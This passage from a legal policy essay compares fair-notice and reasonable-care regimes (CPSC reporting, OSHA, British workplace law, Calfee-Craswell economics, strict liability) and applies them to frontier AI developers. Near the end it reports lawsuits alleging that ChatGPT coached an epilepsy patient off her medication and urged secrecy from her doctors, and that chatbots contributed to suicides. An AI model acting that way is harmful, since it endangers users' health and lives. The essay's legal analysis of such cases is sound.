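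A defendant in such a case could argue that phrases such as "could create" and "substantial" are too vague to justify prison. Chu and Loh would have had difficulty making that argument. A criminal conviction required a "knowing and willful" failure to report, which weakens a vagueness argument under *Hoffman Estates*. According to Courthouse News, Judge Fischer thought the two men knew beyond doubt from complaints and tests that the dehumidifiers could burst into flames.

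At sentencing, the parties disputed how much consumers had lost and how large a part each man had played, not what the duty meant. Both men then appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

In a more recent case, Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of air conditioners, told the CPSC that it knew of two fires and had stopped selling the product. It allegedly knew of at least 16 fires and was still selling it. The product was eventually linked to more than 40 fires and one death. In April 2026 a court fined the company $8 million, on top of a $16 million civil penalty, according to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026).

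These prosecutions leave little doubt about what the duty requires in obvious cases. They give little guidance to an honest company that has sold 50,000 heaters and received two complaints of smoke, though its safest course is to report them. They give no guidance on how to design its next heater. The system also relies on companies to disclose information that may lead to a recall of their own products.

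### What the regulator must prove about a workplace

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the federal government write specific workplace standards. Its General Duty Clause covers hazards that those standards miss. The clause requires each employer to provide a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses the general duty clause only where no specific standard applies to the hazard. OSHA (1979) explained in a letter that an employer who complies with a specific standard counts as complying with the clause for the hazard that the standard covers. But in a 1987 case about General Dynamics, the D.C. Circuit held that an employer cannot rely on a standard it knows is inadequate.

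To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA has to show that:

1. the workplace had a hazard that the employer or its industry recognised;
2. the hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to; and
3. the employer had a feasible way to remove the hazard or materially reduce it.

The recognition requirement gives employers some of the notice that a bare duty of care lacks. OSHA can satisfy it with evidence of what the employer knew, or of what safety experts familiar with the industry generally knew. OSHA often uses voluntary industry standards as evidence. The hazard doesn't have to be visible, and an appeals court applied the clause to a smelter in Omaha where only instruments could measure the lead in the air.

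An employer can recognise a hazard without knowing what to do about it, a problem the D.C. Circuit dealt with in *National Realty* (1973). According to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, a foreman, O. C. Smith, was riding on the running board of a front-end loader as it went down a dirt ramp. The engine stalled, Smith jumped off, and the loader toppled from the ramp and killed him. The company already had a policy against riding on equipment.

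The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, held the company responsible. The D.C. Circuit set that decision aside. Judge Skelly Wright accepted that the hazard could kill and that the industry recognised it. He was also willing to treat serious harm as likely unless it would take a freakish combination of events. But no employer can stop every reckless act by an employee, so Smith's death didn't prove that the company had done too little.

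Wright held that the Secretary of Labor, who enforces the Act, has to specify the steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. For National Realty, these steps might have been better training, closer supervision or stricter discipline, but the government had offered no evidence about any of them. The Review Commission had suggested some improvements of its own, but the company had no chance to answer them at the hearing.

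Soon afterwards, concurring in OSHRC's *Granite Seabro Corp*, Commissioner Cleary drew the lesson that the Secretary must "fashion and defend his own theory" and that the Review Commission cannot do it for him.

*National Realty* therefore requires the government to name the measure x that the FTC's order against LabMD left out. The employer can reply that x is impossible or wouldn't have prevented the accident, but it can't win just by showing that x is expensive. But Wright added that if a precaution would clearly threaten an employer's survival, the Secretary should propose it in a regulation, so that the industry can comment first.

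The weakness of *National Realty* is that an employer may first learn of the missing precaution from a citation or at a hearing, long after it chose its safeguards. The decision still makes the dispute fairer and gives other employers something specific to read afterwards, which the FTC's complaints about failures "taken together" often didn't.

### Whether industry custom limits the duty

OSHA's general rules on protective equipment raised more fair notice problems than the General Duty Clause. A construction rule made employers responsible for requiring "appropriate personal protective equipment" wherever workers faced "hazardous conditions". It didn't say, for example, when a worker needed a safety belt. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit found an early version of the rule too vague to enforce against an employer whose workers were forty feet above the ground without safety lines.

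Most courts preferred to uphold vague workplace safety rules by interpreting them to require what a reasonable person would do. In a case involving the steel company Bristol, the Fourth Circuit noted that courts had applied some form of this test to both the General Duty Clause and the general safety regulations to satisfy due process. But courts disagreed about whether an employer could meet the standard by doing only what its competitors did.

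In *Cape and Vineyard* (1975), a case involving an electricity company, the First Circuit asked whether a reasonably prudent person familiar with the industry would have protected workers against the hazard. The judges expected industry custom to determine the answer in most cases. But like Hand in the tugboat case, they recognised that a whole industry might be negligent.

In *B&B Insulation* (1978), the Fifth Circuit refused to go that far. It judged an insulation contractor, whose workers had no safety belts, by the customary practice of firms in its trade. The court held that the government should write a specific standard if it wanted a higher level of safety than the industry practised. In 1981 the Fifth Circuit explained that OSHA could also win by proving that the employer actually knew its workers needed the equipment.

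The Fifth Circuit has the better argument on notice, because OSHA was seeking a penalty rather than compensation, and a firm that does what every competitor does has little reason to expect a penalty. But under its rule, employers who share an unsafe practice avoid penalties until the regulator finishes writing a standard. The problem would be worse in an industry with only a few firms, which can see what the others are doing and keep customary precautions low. The exception for actual knowledge of a hazard helps, but it also gives employers a reason not to look closely for hazards.

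The Second Circuit's *Gen. Elec. Co. v. Occupational Saf. & Health Review Comm'n* (1976) shows that a general rule can leave much unclear even when everyone agrees on the equipment. OSHA first accused General Electric of failing to provide protective equipment, then argued instead that the company had done too little to make employees use it. The change troubled the judges, who wrote that if employers had to do more than give instructions but less than guarantee use, a fuller standard would give "useful guidance" to employers and courts.

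### The British approach

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers owe a similar duty to other people their work puts at risk. Breaking either duty is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt.

The Court of Appeal explained the phrase "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case under an older mining law. The unsupported side of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that supporting every such road would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it had to make that assessment before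 any accident. The Board had not shown that supporting this particular road would have been disproportionate, so the miner's widow won.

British law demands more than Hand's test. Suppose a machine guard costs £150,000 and would prevent £100,000 of expected injury. Hand's test would let a firm leave it out, but a British employer probably couldn't, because the guard costs only one and a half times the harm it prevents. If the guard cost £5 million, the employer could almost certainly leave it out legally. The courts have not fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so employers know they may have to spend more than the value of the harm prevented, but not exactly how much more.

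Section 40 of the Act also requires employers to prove any claim that they did everything reasonably practicable. In *R v. Chargot* (2008), which followed a worker's death under an overturned dumper truck, the House of Lords held that prosecutors need to prove only that the employer exposed people to a real risk. They don't have to identify each precaution the employer should have taken, although in some cases they will need to explain where the danger lay. Under *National Realty*, an American employer could insist that the government name the missing precautions.

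The Court of Appeal upheld this reversed burden in *R v. Davies* (2002), partly because an employer knows better than a prosecutor what it did and why. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't help employers know beforehand what the law requires. An American legislature would struggle to copy this in a criminal law, because US prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but it would have more freedom with civil penalties.

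Approved codes of practice give employers much of the missing notice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issues them after consultation and with a minister's consent. A code gives practical advice about a particular kind of work or danger, and ignoring it is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors prove that an employer failed to follow a relevant part of the code, under section 17 the court must treat the breach as proved unless the employer shows it complied with the law in some other way.

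Suppose an approved code told factories to inspect the guard on a cutting machine every week. A factory that inspected it monthly would start at a disadvantage if it went to trial. It could still win by proving that a sensor stopped the blade whenever the guard moved, and that this protected workers at least as well. Employers therefore have a definite instruction to follow, but they can use a better method if they are prepared to defend it in court.

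The HSE also tells employers in its codes that following the advice is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. Companies could not get this assurance from the FTC's security guide. But the HSE can write a good code only after it has learned which precautions work, so an employer facing a new hazard may have nothing to rely on except the general duty and any improvement notice from an inspector.

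| Regime | Source of notice | Burden of proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle defects | Failures, complaints and warranty claims | The government proves a significant number of failures and an unreasonable risk; the maker proves gross abuse | The evidence arrives after people are driving the vehicles |
| US vehicle standards | The standard and its test procedure | The government proves that the vehicle failed a requirement the maker could have identified | One missing test condition can defeat a recall |
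| US consumer-product reporting | The company's own information, read with the CPSC's factors and deadlines | The government proves a failure to report, which must be knowing and willful for a crime | Companies have to volunteer bad news, and get no guidance on design |
| US General Duty Clause | What the employer and its industry know about the hazard | OSHA proves every element, including a feasible remedy | The employer may first hear of the remedy in a citation or at a hearing |
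| US general protective-equipment rules | Industry custom and the employer's own knowledge | OSHA proves that a reasonable employer would have required the equipment | Courts disagree about custom, and a careless industry can benefit from it |
| British 1974 Act | Approved codes, guidance and the gross disproportion test | Prosecutors prove exposure to risk; the employer proves that it could not reasonably have done more | An employer facing a new hazard may have no code to follow and still bears the burden |

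## How do companies behave when the standard is uncertain?

An uncertain standard can lead a company to take too much care or too little. A company that roughly knows what a court will require tends to take too much, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. A company with almost no idea tends to take too little, because extra care barely changes that chance. These predictions come mostly from economic theory. There is only a little evidence on how companies behave, and the best-known experiment concerns the people who judge them.

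### When a rule is worth writing

In Kaplow's 1992 analysis, rules cost more to write than standards but less to use, because each firm may have to pay for advice on what a standard requires. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how often the same situation comes up.

Suppose a legislature could spend $5 million to work out the right safeguard for one kind of AI system. Without a rule, a developer spends $100,000 on advice each time it makes a decision about that safeguard. The rule would save developers at most $1 million if they face the decision ten times, but up to $100 million if they face it a thousand times.

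Standards suit varied conduct better than rules do. When a thousand decisions each raise a different question, each situation is rare, and a legislature that wrote a rule for every situation it could imagine would waste most of its work on ones that never arose.

Frontier AI developers are few and their systems change quickly, so Kaplow's analysis seems to favour a standard for most of what they do. But developers make some decisions over and over, such as which employees may copy a model, and a legislature could write rules for those.

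Kaplow also argued that if legal advice about a standard is expensive, some firms will act without it, so their conduct may follow a rule more closely than a standard. A large AI company can afford the advice, but its lawyers may not know what the standard requires.

### Too much care and too little

The standard economic account of this problem is *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the FTC's Bureau of Economics that became a journal article in 1986. It models a firm that has to choose its level of care before it knows where a court will set the standard.

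Suppose an accident would cost other people $2 billion, and a developer can choose among five levels of spending on safeguards.

| Spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.0% | $80 million | $90 million |
| $20 million | 2.1% | $42 million | $62 million |
| $30 million | 1.5% | $30 million | $60 million |
| $40 million | 1.2% | $24 million | $64 million |
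| $50 million | 1.0% | $20 million | $70 million |

The best level of spending for society is $30 million, where the total is lowest. If the developer knew that a court would require exactly that much, it would spend $30 million. It would then owe nothing if an accident happened anyway, whereas spending only $20 million would cost it $62 million on average, including compensation.

Now suppose the developer isn't sure what the court will require. If it spends $30 million and an accident happens, it has a 50% chance of losing in court. Spending another $10 million would nearly eliminate that chance if the uncertainty is narrow, but would cut it only to 45% if the uncertainty is wide. The developer's expected cost is its spending, plus the expected harm multiplied by its chance of losing.

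| Spending | Chance of losing, narrow uncertainty | Developer's expected cost | Chance of losing, wide uncertainty | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | $90.0 million | 60% | $58.0 million |
| $20 million | 95% | $59.9 million | 55% | **$43.1 million** |
| $30 million | 50% | $45.0 million | 50% | $45.0 million |
| $40 million | 5% | **$41.2 million** | 45% | $50.8 million |
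| $50 million | 0% | $50.0 million | 40% | $58.0 million |

When uncertainty is narrow, the developer spends $40 million, which is too much because the last $10 million prevents only $6 million of harm. It spends that $10 million anyway because doing so cuts its expected payments by $13.8 million. When uncertainty is wide, the developer spends $20 million, which is too little. Another $10 million would prevent $12 million of harm, but the developer doesn't spend it because it would reduce its expected payments by only $8.1 million.

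Calfee and Craswell give the general condition. Let x be the riskiness of the firm's conduct and x* its best level for society. L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the chance that a court holds the firm liable. The firm takes too much care if

F′(x*) × L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*)

and too little if the left side is smaller. The dashes mark how fast each quantity rises as conduct becomes riskier. The left side is the firm's gain from becoming a little less likely to lose in court. The right side is the part of the prevented harm that the firm ignores, because it might have escaped liability anyway.

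This is a problem for preventing rare disasters. Even if courts err equally in both directions, companies are most likely to take too little care when the best level of care would cut the risk of an accident almost to zero. In the simplest version of the model, a larger disaster with the same probability doesn't make this less likely, because the size of the loss multiplies both sides of the condition for taking too little care.

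Whether uncertainty can lead to too much care depends on how courts calculate damages. In the tables, a careless developer pays for the whole accident, including the risk that would have remained with reasonable care. Common-law courts sometimes do this when care would only have changed the odds of an accident. If the developer paid only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, it would have no reason to take too much care, so uncertainty could only lead to too little. FindLaw also treats these two ways of calculating damages separately in its account of legal error. Firms that dislike risk take more care than in the tables.

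Larger penalties don't reliably solve the problem. With wide uncertainty, raising damages by half would lead the developer to spend the right amount, $30 million, but with narrow uncertainty the court would have to cut damages by about 30% to get the same result. A legislature that doesn't know how uncertain developers are about the standard can't tell whether to raise or lower the penalty.

Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that more uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will object to what a firm has done, while the firm gains nothing from exceeding the requirement by a wide margin. They are therefore not surprised that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. An AI company that asks for clear rules may want certainty more than lenient treatment.

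### What people decide after an accident

Courts usually judge a company's precautions knowing that an accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this knowledge affects people's judgment. They played about thirty minutes of recorded testimony, with slides, to each of 76 Stanford undergraduates.

In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to keep an operator there through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's test, the city needed an operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was more than 10%.

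One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to have an operator. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. The judge also warned some of them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

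| Group | People who thought the city needed an operator |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

A majority of the trial group condemned a decision that three quarters of the planning group would have made, and the warning made almost no difference. The warning may have been too mild, since Kamin and Rachlinski note that the techniques that reduced the bias in earlier studies made people write down reasons or facts supporting other outcomes.

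The trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because among people who reached the same decision, the estimates were about the same with and without knowledge of the flood. Some may have decided first and then picked an estimate above or below 10% to match. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes an accident look more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. The drawbridge study can't fully separate the two.

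The experiment also differed from a real trial in that the students decided alone rather than as a jury, and nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof. A planning hearing is also a different task from assigning blame. Still, professional judges seem to show hindsight bias too. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew about the harm thought they would have foreseen it far more clearly than judges who didn't know actually did, and they were more likely to find negligence.

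Kamin and Rachlinski concluded that companies will respond to hindsight bias by spending more on precautions than the precautions are worth. Calfee and Craswell's reasoning implies that this happens only where extra spending still protects the company from liability. Suppose that, in the example with wide uncertainty, hindsight adds 30 percentage points to the developer's chance of losing at every level of spending. The developer would then raise its spending from $20 million to the right amount, $30 million, because it is now likely enough to lose that it has to take most of the harm into account. Hindsight bias could therefore improve safety while treating a careful developer unfairly.

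### Vague and specific instructions

Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, studied people who had to follow instructions rather than judge others. Participants edited a document under one of eight conditions, which varied whether the instructions were detailed or general, whether there was a reference to good faith, and whether there was monitoring. The experiment measured compliance separately from the quality of the work, because someone can follow every instruction and still edit badly.

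The researchers expected detailed instructions with monitoring to increase compliance but harm performance and trust, and expected detailed instructions to work better with an appeal to good faith. In a task where people needed guidance, they performed better with specific instructions than with a vague standard. This result supports giving developers concrete advice where someone knows what good practice is. It is much weaker evidence for a detailed list of AI safeguards, because an experienced editor can say what a well-edited page looks like, but nobody has comparable experience of preventing AI catastrophes.

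Neither experiment shows how a large company would behave. The Stanford students are a fair substitute for jurors, and the editors somewhat resemble employees carrying out a company policy, but none of them had lawyers, shareholders or a product launch that would lose millions of dollars if delayed by a month. A company with good lawyers is less likely than a student to misunderstand a vague instruction and more likely to find a convenient reading of it. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that lower uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions. The second claim fits the developer with wide uncertainty better than the developer that overspends.

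### When firms write their own safety plans

Some laws require each firm to write a safety plan and follow it, and recent AI disclosure laws do something similar with frontier safety frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compared this approach with laws that prescribe a technology and laws that require a result. Their examples came from food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention. A food processor, for instance, identifies the steps at which contamination could occur, sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it meets the limits.

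They argued that having each firm write its own plan works best when firms differ too much for one technical rule and the regulator can't easily measure the result it wants. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, where a regulator can't observe a small change in the chance of a rare accident. The firm also has notice of what the plan requires, because it wrote the plan. But if the law requires the plan to be reasonable, the firm still has to guess whether its plan is good enough. If the law requires only that the firm follow its plan, the firm has a reason to promise very little.

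It is easier to check whether a plan works for some risks than for others. A factory can measure its pollution every year to see whether its plan reduced it, but a developer may never learn whether its plan to prevent a catastrophe worked.

Firms may not follow the plans they have. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied firms in China that held certificates for international management standards. It found that the firms chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, and whether they expected customers to punish them. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that AI laws could similarly produce "accountability theatre", in which companies generate paperwork without becoming safer. A frontier developer's customers may put little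 pressure on it, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not its customers.

### Would strict liability avoid the problem?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so it doesn't have to guess what a court will call reasonable. US law already applies this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. In the example, the developer's expected cost becomes its spending plus the expected harm, so it spends $30 million, which is the right amount.

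Steven Shavell, a legal economist, described a further advantage of strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a railway that takes reasonable care against sparks pays nothing for the fires that happen anyway, so it ignores those fires when it decides how many trains to run. Under strict liability it pays for every fire, so it runs another train only if the train is worth more than the damage from the fires it is likely to cause. Calfee and Craswell report Shavell's finding that a negligence court could partly compensate for the extra trains by requiring more spending on spark prevention than would otherwise be best. A developer's equivalent of running more trains is training more models and releasing them more widely.

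The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants to apply this rule to frontier developers. The model bill summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make them strictly liable if a model caused any of the following, in one event or over any twelve months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
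- serious injury to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause such harm and were trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used. Deployers, universities and end users are exempt. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The institute argues that frontier AI remains very dangerous even with safeguards, and that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design and training.

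The law would still rely on reasonableness if the bill passed. An accident that caused $900 million in property damage and no other listed harm would fall below the threshold, so victims would have to rely on negligence and other existing claims. For models whose weights a developer has released, the bill covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm from later versions and uses, and only for five years.

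Other proposals for stricter liability keep even more of the reasonable-care test. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a separate model bill, would treat frontier models as products. In deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether the developer had "reasonable safety and security protocols" and had done reasonable testing. According to AI Frontiers, a Rhode Island bill, S0358, would make developers pay for injuries to people who weren't using the model if the same act by a human would have been negligent or intentional. A court would then have to decide what a careful human would have done in the AI's place, and that decision could be as hard to predict as one about what a careful developer would have done.

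Even pure strict liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the developer in the example has only $1 billion available for compensation, it treats every $2 billion accident as a $1 billion accident. Its expected cost is $41 million if it spends $20 million on safeguards and $45 million if it spends $30 million, so it spends $20 million. A clear negligence standard would work better, because the developer would owe nothing if it spent the required $30 million, which is less than the $41 million it would expect to lose by spending $20 million. The largest AI companies have far more than $1 billion, but a catastrophe could cost far more than $2 billion, and a company's market value might collapse when victims needed the money.

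Victims must still prove that the model caused the harm. A terrorist who built a weapon might have used three models and a textbook, and the police might never recover the conversations. If victims could prove causation only half the time, the solvent developer would expect to pay for only half the harm and would again spend $20 million.

Insurance could make more money available for victims. Insurers could also inspect developers and require specific safeguards, which would give developers the concrete instructions that the law does not. But without a record of past AI catastrophes, insurers may be unable to tell careful developers from careless ones. If they charge both the same premium, insurance reduces the incentive to take care. The Future of Life Institute describes harm on a scale that no insurer can absorb. That is a good reason to be concerned about frontier AI and to doubt that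 liability alone can control it.

A developer under strict liability knows that it will have to pay, but it still has to find out whether a safeguard cuts the risk by 0.6 percentage points or 0.1. If it is too optimistic, it will spend too little on safeguards. Other developers also wouldn't learn much from lawsuits, because a court that doesn't have to decide whether the defendant was careful has no reason to explain which safeguards would have been enough.

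## What does reasonable care require of a frontier AI developer now?

At the end of 2026, a frontier AI developer can be fairly sure that reasonable care includes testing its models for severe risks, protecting them from theft and keeping dangerous tests away from other people's computers. It is still unclear how much testing is enough, or when a developer must stop training a model or delay a release. No court appears to have decided whether a developer took reasonable care against a catastrophe, so developers must work out their duty from general negligence law, their rivals' published policies and recent accidents.

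### Negligence law already covers AI developers

A victim can sue an AI developer for negligence without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI law. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explained that everyone already owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so a developer can owe it to someone who has never used its model.

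A court can draw on several sources to decide what reasonable care required. If the developer broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court may treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. Ignoring industry standards and best practices also counts heavily against a defendant. Since several companies already test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards against misuse, a developer that did neither would have difficulty arguing that these precautions were impossible.

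In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. That seems too strong, because such standards, like industry custom, are only evidence of reasonable care, and a developer can't know which standard a plaintiff's expert will choose years later.

Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unclear, with little or no case law in 2024 on companies that build general-purpose models. Courts usually excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but they apply that principle flexibly. Some have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought liability would harm society. So even a developer that expects criminals to misuse its model may not know whether a particular state's courts would hold it liable.

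A post on fathomai, the newsletter of an organisation that promotes outside verification of AI safety, argues that the field will have changed so much by the time a case reaches trial that companies will probably learn nothing about reasonable care from the verdict. This is a good argument about the details of a particular test or safeguard, but a weaker one about basic precautions. For example, a verdict in 2032 that a company should have secured its most dangerous model in 2026 would still be useful.

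### When experts disagree about good practice

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, also thinks courts can apply negligence law to AI now, but he doubts that "reasonable care" is the best version of it. The test works well when a community broadly agrees on how to behave, but less well when experts are deeply divided. Choi gives the example of software developers, who have long tried to define reasonable development but remain split into factions, with little evidence that any one method is safer.

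He suggests that courts could borrow the "customary care" standard used for doctors and lawyers. Under that standard, a doctor who follows an established minority school of medicine isn't negligent, even if most doctors think the school is wrong.

Suppose half of frontier developers remove dangerous biology from their training data, while the other half leave it in and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jury applying a reasonable-care standard could decide that one group was careless, whereas a customary-care standard would probably protect both from liability. Customary care would also give developers better notice, because they could look at established practice instead of predicting which side a jury would believe. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices, and experts would have to testify about what the industry does.

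Choi's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a "school" of AI safety might consist of one company. A standard of customary care would also protect a uniformly careless industry, much as the Fifth Circuit's rule on protective equipment does. Kierans and colleagues complain that many developers reveal little about their tests and safety measures, so outsiders may be unable to tell what the custom is.

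Choi himself gives reasons to hope that experts will come to agree. The most capable models all use deep neural networks and a narrow range of design choices, and relatively few people know how to build them. Experts can also agree on some precautions while disagreeing about others. An expert who thinks the risk of AI-designed weapons is exaggerated may still think a company should control who can copy its best model.

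His account of ordinary reasonable care doesn't require developers to adopt new research that few people use in practice, so a developer probably needn't install a monitoring method that appeared in a paper last month.

### What the companies' frameworks share

Developers' frontier safety frameworks are the most accessible evidence of what they consider good practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Common features included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model has reached them, safeguards before release, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). California requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

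A developer that did none of this would have trouble defending itself, but the frameworks are much less useful for deciding close cases. They differ even on which risks are severe enough to track. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

They also differ on when to stop development or release. OpenAI's April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, would no longer pause if it lacked a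 significant lead over a competitor.

Competition is a respectable business reason for these exceptions, but it may not be a good legal defence, because a court can find a whole trade careless, as the tugboat case showed. Rivals' conduct would matter much more under Choi's customary standard.

The frameworks also don't settle how much evidence is enough. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a safety case review to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. An outsider can't tell from either phrase whether a developer needs two weeks of testing or two months. The phrase "reasonably designed" in the FTC's order against LabMD is vague in the same way.

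OpenAI's answers may soon change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

### A company's own words as evidence

A developer that followed its framework can cite it in its defence, but if the developer ignored it, a plaintiff can use it to show what the company considered prudent. American courts generally treat an internal policy as evidence rather than as the legal standard, since a company may promise more than the law requires. A plaintiff may also be able to sue over a false promise as deception, without proving that the safeguards were unreasonable. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

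Public warnings can help prove that a danger was foreseeable. In November 2026 several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, relying heavily on statements by the companies' executives. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites a 2025 remark in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 25% chance that AI would lead to disastrous outcomes. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also cited a financial filing in which Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

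Such statements make it hard for a company to claim that it never imagined a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence that it took too little care, because they don't identify a precaution it should have taken.

In a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan of about 25 days for her to stop taking her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives lower authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents cite the Model Spec to argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and could have set one on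 medical advice.

In Hand's terms, this is an argument that the burden of the precaution was low. OpenAI could reply that the burden includes the useful answers people would lose, since more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. That reply would be stronger against a ban on all medical advice than against a narrow rule on stopping prescribed drugs. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when the article appeared.

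OpenAI withdrew the model Wan had used from its consumer app the day after she died. American courts usually don't let plaintiffs prove carelessness by pointing to a fix the defendant made later, because that would discourage companies from fixing things. The rule doesn't protect records made before an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies will therefore avoid investigating their models' risks or writing down what they find. They suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate, or make a proper investigation count as evidence of care.

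### What courts have decided

Most rulings against AI developers so far have only allowed cases to continue. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died by suicide after using a role-playing chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. According to fathomai, the negligence claim survived because the plaintiff alleged that the developers knew of the product's risks when they released it. The court did not decide whether they had been careless.

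Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. Like the FTC's data security settlements, these agreements leave other companies without a ruling on which safeguards would have been enough.

Another ruling, in April 2026, was about which court should hear a case. A man had killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked Chief Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause a federal lawsuit over the deaths because a similar one was under way in state court. He refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The claims include negligent design, Courthouse News reports. The Daily Journal adds that Seeborg thought a failure-to-warn claim depended on which risks the defendants knew about, which might differ between self-harm and harm to others.

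A San Francisco court is handling twelve other ChatGPT cases together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that in four of them, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it violated California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If that argument succeeds, a jury won't have to choose between competing experts on chatbot safety, and OpenAI can't say that the prohibition was hidden. But the plaintiffs will have to explain how OpenAI could have deliberately encouraged suicide through text that its software wrote.

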